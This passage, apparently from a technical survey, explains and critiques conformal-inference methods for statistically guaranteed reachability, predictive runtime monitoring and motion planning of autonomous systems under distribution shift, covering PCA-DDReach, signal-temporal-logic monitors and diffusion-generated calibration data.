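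The guarantees in the tests nevertheless hold, because the proof uses the assumption about trajectories in only one step. That step relies on the data processing inequality, by which applying the same calculation to samples from two distributions cannot increase the distance between the distributions. A residual is calculated from a trajectory, so a small shift between trajectories implies a small shift between residuals. The rest of the proof uses only the residuals and the fact that the real system starts inside the initial set.

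A user can therefore skip this step and directly assume a limit on the shift in the residuals. The theorem of Cauchois and colleagues already has this form, and Hashemi and colleagues adopted it in *PCA-DDReach*, where τ is the distance between the two residual distributions. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) also bounds the loss of coverage by the shift between residuals and notes that a bound based on the raw data can be "significantly more loose".

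Even a limit on the total variation distance between the residual distributions is stricter than necessary. The guarantee depends only on the probability that the residual stays below a threshold, so it is enough to limit the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest change in that probability across all thresholds. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proves coverage bounds based on this distance. In one of its examples, a bound based on total variation distance guarantees nothing, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound supports an interval with 90% coverage in large samples.

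The disadvantage of using residuals is that their shift depends on the surrogate model as well as on the simulator and the vehicle. If a surrogate predicts the average motion almost perfectly, its residuals are mostly noise, so stronger noise changes their distribution greatly. A crude surrogate's large errors can hide the same change in noise, so its residual shift may be smaller even though its margins are wider. Engineers who retrain the surrogate or change the scaling factors therefore have to justify τ again, and knowing the vehicle alone is not enough to do so.

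## Larger systems, runtime monitoring and planning under shift

The 2024 method uses a single large network, which is hard to train for long trajectories and makes exact star sets impractical. In *PCA-DDReach*, presented in May 2025, Hashemi and colleagues replace it with many small networks and change the shape of the error margin. Two other papers by Deshmukh and co-authors use the same kind of error bound while a system is running, one to predict whether the system will meet a requirement and the other to steer a vehicle around others.

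### Small networks and tilted error boxes

The researchers divide the trajectory into segments and train a separate network to predict each one directly from the initial state, so errors do not build up from one network to the next as they did in the 2023 chain. The networks can train in parallel, and they are often small enough to analyze exactly with star sets. In all three tests, each segment is a single time step.

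The 2024 method encloses the prediction errors in a box centered on zero, with sides parallel to the axes of the state components. This shape wastes space if the surrogate has a consistent bias or if errors in different components tend to be correlated. Suppose a state has two components, and the errors at some step fill a narrow strip centered at (1, 1) that extends 2 units each way along the rising diagonal and 0.2 units each way across it. An upright box centered on zero needs an area of about 26 to contain the strip. Moving the box's center to (1, 1) reduces the area to 9.7, and also tilting the box to line up with the strip reduces it to 1.6.

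To find the center and the tilt, the researchers use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that identifies the directions in which data vary most. They apply it to the surrogate's errors on the training trajectories, separately for each segment. They then measure every error from the new center and along the new directions. If r₁, r₂, … are the errors measured this way, and ω₁, ω₂, … are their largest absolute values in the training data, the residual of a trajectory is

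R = max(|r₁|/ω₁, |r₂|/ω₂, …).

The rest of the method stays the same. If a new trajectory's residual is within the conformal bound R*, its errors lie inside tilted boxes with half-widths ωⱼR*. The guarantee is as strong as before because conformal inference works with any residual whose formula is fixed before the calibration trajectories are drawn. If PCA finds poor directions, the boxes are larger than necessary but still valid.

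Working in segments also keeps the PCA manageable. The longest trajectory in the tests has 108,000 numbers, and a table of how each varies with every other would have more than 11 billion entries. With one-step segments, the largest table is 27 by 27. But the boxes ignore any link between errors at different time steps, although errors at neighboring steps are often similar.

### Tests with up to 4,500 time steps

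The table compares the three tests in *PCA-DDReach* with the 99.99% quadcopter test from the 2024 paper by Hashemi and colleagues. The first of the three repeats that quadcopter test.

| | Hovering quadcopter, 2024 method | Hovering quadcopter, PCA-DDReach | Quadcopter flying to several goals | Powertrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State components n | 12 | 12 | 12 | 27 |
| Time steps covered | 100 | 100 | 4,501 | 4,000 |
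| Confidence level δ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 95% |
| Shift radius τ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Networks trained | 1 | 100 | 451 | 400 |
| Training time | 124 min | 40 s each | 34 s each | 41 s each |
| Star-set method | approximate | exact | exact | approximate |
| Reachability computation | 160 s | 1.43 s per step | 0.03 s per step | 0.06 s per step |
| Calibration trajectories L | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

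For the hovering quadcopter, the exact computation takes about 143 seconds in total, slightly less than the approximate one took in 2024, and training is much faster. With 18 networks training at a time, as in the tests, all 100 would take about four minutes.

The researchers show the smaller flowpipe only in plots, without saying how much smaller it is. The plots show one state component at a time. Tilting the boxes should help little there, because any tilted box that contains the errors is at least as wide in each component as an upright box drawn tightly around them. The visible improvement therefore probably comes from the exact star sets, the new centers and more accurate networks. Tilting helps when a safety question involves several components together, such as whether the quadcopter can be both low and descending fast.

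For the two longer tests, the researchers trained a network for every tenth time step and interpolated between neighboring networks. Calibration measures the error of the interpolated predictions, so the guarantee also covers the interpolated steps. In the goal-reaching test, the 2023 method would have needed about 540 million calibration trajectories because of its union bound.

The powertrain is a simulated vehicle drive with 27 state components and three modes of operation. The researchers simulated it for two seconds and chose it partly because it is very sensitive to noise. It is the only one of the three tests with a distribution shift: the process noise in the "real" powertrain has 20% higher variance than in the simulator, or about 9.5% higher standard deviation. To guarantee 95% coverage under a shift of up to 0.04, the researchers calibrated at 99%, using the 9,902nd smallest of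 the 10,000 residuals.

They call 0.04 a valid upper bound on the shift between the residuals but report no estimate to support it. In the 2024 tests, increases of 34–48% in the noise's standard deviation produced estimated shifts of 0.14–0.24. Scaling these down to a 9.5% increase gives about 0.04–0.05, so the bound is plausible but leaves no room for error. If the true shift were 0.05, the guarantee would be 94%. They also do not report how many trajectories stayed inside any of the three flowpipes. The powertrain test therefore shows that the calculation is feasible at this size, but not how well the flowpipe performs under the shift.

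The margin at a given time step is still the same for every trajectory, regardless of how accurate the surrogate is in the region that trajectory passes through. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the margin depend on the state. It studies vehicles whose equations of motion are known but whose position estimates come from a neural network that processes camera or LiDAR data. The method divides the state space into regions and computes a separate error bound for each, with failure probabilities that add up to ε. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries and gives regions with large errors a bigger share of ε. The union bound is less conservative here than in the 2023 method because it combines a limited number of regions instead of hundreds of trajectory components.

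In tests on a simple simulated car and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this approach gave significantly smaller reach sets than error bounds that vary only with time. But it needs the equations that Deshmukh's group does without, and it doesn't account for distribution shift.

### Predicting during a run whether a requirement will hold

A flowpipe computed in advance does not account for what happens once the system is moving. After two seconds of flight, a drone's current state rules out many of the positions that seemed possible at the start. In the thesis *Multi-step reachability with asymmetric conformal prediction for safety-critical autonomous systems*, Chaabra (2025) therefore recomputes the flowpipe from the current state repeatedly during the run, each time over a limited horizon. Chaabra also calculates separate upper and lower margins, so if the surrogate mostly errs in one direction,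 the flowpipe has extra room only on that side.

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues had already used partly observed runs to answer the narrower question of whether a run will meet a given requirement. They write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "the aircraft stays at least 60 feet high for the next 105 time steps". Each run gets a score, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and larger if it does so by a wider margin. For the aircraft, the score is its lowest altitude minus 60. If a requirement has two parts that must both hold, the score is the lower of their scores.

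Partway through the run, a neural network predicts the remaining states from those observed so far. The monitor calculates a score for the combined observed and predicted run, but this score may be too high. Zhao and colleagues define the residual as the predicted score minus the true score, and use calibration runs to find a bound R* on it. With probability δ, the true score is at least the predicted score minus R*. For example, if the predicted score is 12 feet and R* is 8 feet, the monitor reports a lower bound of 4 feet.

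The monitor uses robust conformal inference to allow for a shift. In the aircraft test, with δ = 80%, τ = 0.142 and 2,000 calibration runs, R* is the 1,885th smallest residual instead of the 1,601st.

In the theorem by Zhao and colleagues, the probability δ is an average over all runs, including those in which the monitor raises an alarm. This is weaker than their claim that a run meets the requirement with probability δ whenever the lower bound is positive. Suppose a monitor with δ = 80% reports half of all runs as safe. The theorem limits false reports of safety to 20% of all runs, which could be 40% of the runs reported as safe. The guarantee also applies to only one reporting time, so a monitor that reports at every step has a higher chance of being wrong at least once.

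The score alone does not show why a run is in danger, so the researchers offer two other versions of the monitor. These calculate a lower bound for each condition at each future time step, such as for the arm's speed half a second from now. One version starts from the errors in the predicted states, and the other from the errors in each condition's score. Both take the largest scaled error as the residual, as the 2024 reachability method does. An earlier monitor by Lindemann, Qin and others used a union bound over the predicted steps instead. With 13 steps and δ = 80%, that monitor could have tolerated a shift of at most 0.015.

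In the aircraft test, all runs were noisy copies of one simulated F-16 flight, with more noise in deployment. The basic monitor reached the 80% target only with the correction. The two more detailed monitors reached it even without the correction, because their bounds are more conservative.

The other test used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down at a target. The arm must move slowly when the box is near the inspector. In deployment, the box's starting position was drawn from a square shifted by one centimeter in both directions. The researchers estimated a distribution shift of 0.051 for the basic monitor and 0.076 for the detailed ones, and the detailed monitors' coverage was above 80%. But they discarded all runs in which the arm failed to place the box near its target, so the test leaves out some failures that such a monitor should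 predict.

An engineer could have calculated τ here without any deployment data. The two squares of starting positions have sides of 20 centimeters and overlap in 0.95², or 90.25%, of their area, so the total variation distance between the starting positions is 0.0975. If nothing else changes, the shift between whole trajectories is also 0.0975, and the shift between residuals cannot be larger. Discarding the failed runs could alter these figures slightly. An engineer who expected boxes to be misplaced by up to this much could therefore have calibrated at 89.75%, compared with about 85% using the estimate of 0.051.

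*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the monitors to simulated swarms of 5, 7 and 10 drones. The requirements now include communication, for example that a drone can always reach another one flying below 50 meters quickly enough. For 10 drones, the basic monitor takes 47 seconds to calibrate and then 0.09 seconds to check a run. The detailed monitor that starts from state errors takes nearly 8 seconds per run because it searches for the worst case within each error region.

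Lowering the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9, a change of less than 2%, gave an estimated shift of 0.172 for a requirement on a single drone. That shift would use up most of the 20% failure probability the researchers allowed, so the monitor has to calibrate at 97.2%.

The researchers also compared three prediction networks at a 70% coverage target, using 100 test runs for each. The basic monitor's coverage was 69%, 78% and 87%. With 100 runs, 69% is within sampling error of the target. The 87% came from the least accurate network, whose large errors led to a wide margin and a lower bound that gave little information about individual runs.

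### Planning with synthetic calibration data

When a self-driving car enters heavier traffic, other road users move differently, but the car can observe that the traffic is heavier. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference (L4DC), June 2026) uses such observable conditions. It produces calibration data for the conditions the car is facing with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into realistic samples.

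The method has five steps:

1. Before deployment, the researchers record how other vehicles move under various conditions, and how far a prediction network's forecasts are from their true positions.
2. They train the diffusion model to generate such forecast errors for a given condition, time, forecast length and vehicle.
3. In deployment, the car observes the current condition for a short time.
4. The diffusion model generates errors for this condition. The largest scaled error in each synthetic run is its residual, and conformal inference turns these residuals into a bound, with an extra allowance for differences between synthetic and real errors.
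5. The bound gives a region around each vehicle's predicted positions. The car plans a route that avoids all of these regions, drives the first part of it and plans again.

The researchers generate errors instead of whole trajectories because doing so is faster. The residual covers every planning time in the run, so the guarantee does not weaken each time the car replans. If the regions are valid and the planner always finds a route, the car avoids collisions throughout the run with probability δ.

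The theorem assumes that the planner always finds a route, but wide regions can block every path, and the theorem does not cover what the car does then. It also takes the other vehicles' behavior as given. If those vehicles react to the car, its plans change the distribution that the regions depend on. Rahaman and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

They tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor, where one vehicle approaches the car in its own lane and another travels in the same direction in the other lane. They created ten environments with increasingly large shifts and trained the diffusion model on every second one. The observed condition was the other vehicles' average sideways speed. The target was 90%, and there were four versions of the planner:

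- With calibration data from one fixed condition, there were frequent collisions if the car planned only once at the start.
- With synthetic data for the observed condition but no extra allowance, some collisions remained.
- With an allowance estimated from test data, the car was almost always safe and the regions met the 90% target in all ten environments.
- With an allowance calculated from the diffusion model's own error, the results were similarly good.

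Replanning during the run prevented many collisions in the first two versions, even when the regions missed their coverage target. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that the regions are valid, and their coverage has to be checked separately. Four of the five environments absent from the diffusion model's training data lie between two that were in it, so the tests provide little evidence about conditions outside the training range.

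Planning took 42 milliseconds per step without synthetic data and under half a second with 500–1,000 synthetic samples. The researchers consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated car's time step is 125 milliseconds. Generating all the samples once, right after the car observes the condition, would avoid the delay.

### What remains of the shift radius

The user must still know a shift radius, which is a limit on the shift between the synthetic residuals and the real ones. Rahaman and colleagues write that "without any prior knowledge, it is not possible to know the distribution shift". The method reduces the shift to guard against, provided the diffusion model is accurate and the observed condition captures what has changed.

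They also measure this shift with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a simulated drone and a real one always stop one centimeter apart, the total variation distance is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is one centimeter. Widening the margin by a centimeter restores the guarantee at the same confidence level, so the 1 − τ ceiling does not apply. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) also uses this distance for reach sets.

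This simple correction requires a limit on the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the farthest that any part of the probability moves. Rahaman and colleagues calculate their allowance with a formula that limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is a root-mean-square average. If 1% of the probability moves by 10 units and the rest does not move, the average is 1 but the maximum is 10, so adding 1 to the margin may not be enough. The calculated allowance therefore does not guarantee 90%, although it worked in the tests.

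A different correction would close this gap. If the average is at most w, then for any chosen distance s, at most w²/s² of the probability moves farther than s. The user can add s to the margin and raise the calibration level by w²/s². For w = 0.1 and s = 0.5, this means adding 0.5 and calibrating at 94% instead of 90%. The paper's appendix contains a theorem for combined corrections of this kind.

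Another problem is that the formula applies to individual forecast errors, while the residual is the largest of many. The diffusion model generates each error separately, so it does not reproduce how real errors rise and fall together. This probably makes the regions too wide, because the largest of many independent errors tends to exceed the largest of many correlated ones. The derivation does not account for this difference.

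Both ways of setting the allowance in the tests use data from the deployed system, so direct calibration is again an alternative. It needs only nine runs for a 90% target. The synthetic data are more useful in a condition with no real runs, where Rahaman and colleagues propose estimating the shift from real runs in the most similar known conditions.

This replaces the assumption of a known τ with the assumptions that similar conditions have similar errors and that nothing else important has changed. An engineer can check the first by leaving out a known condition and predicting its errors from the others. The second is harder to check. For example, if the car monitors only traffic density and it starts to rain, the diffusion model keeps generating errors for dry roads, and the shift estimated from other dry days is too small.
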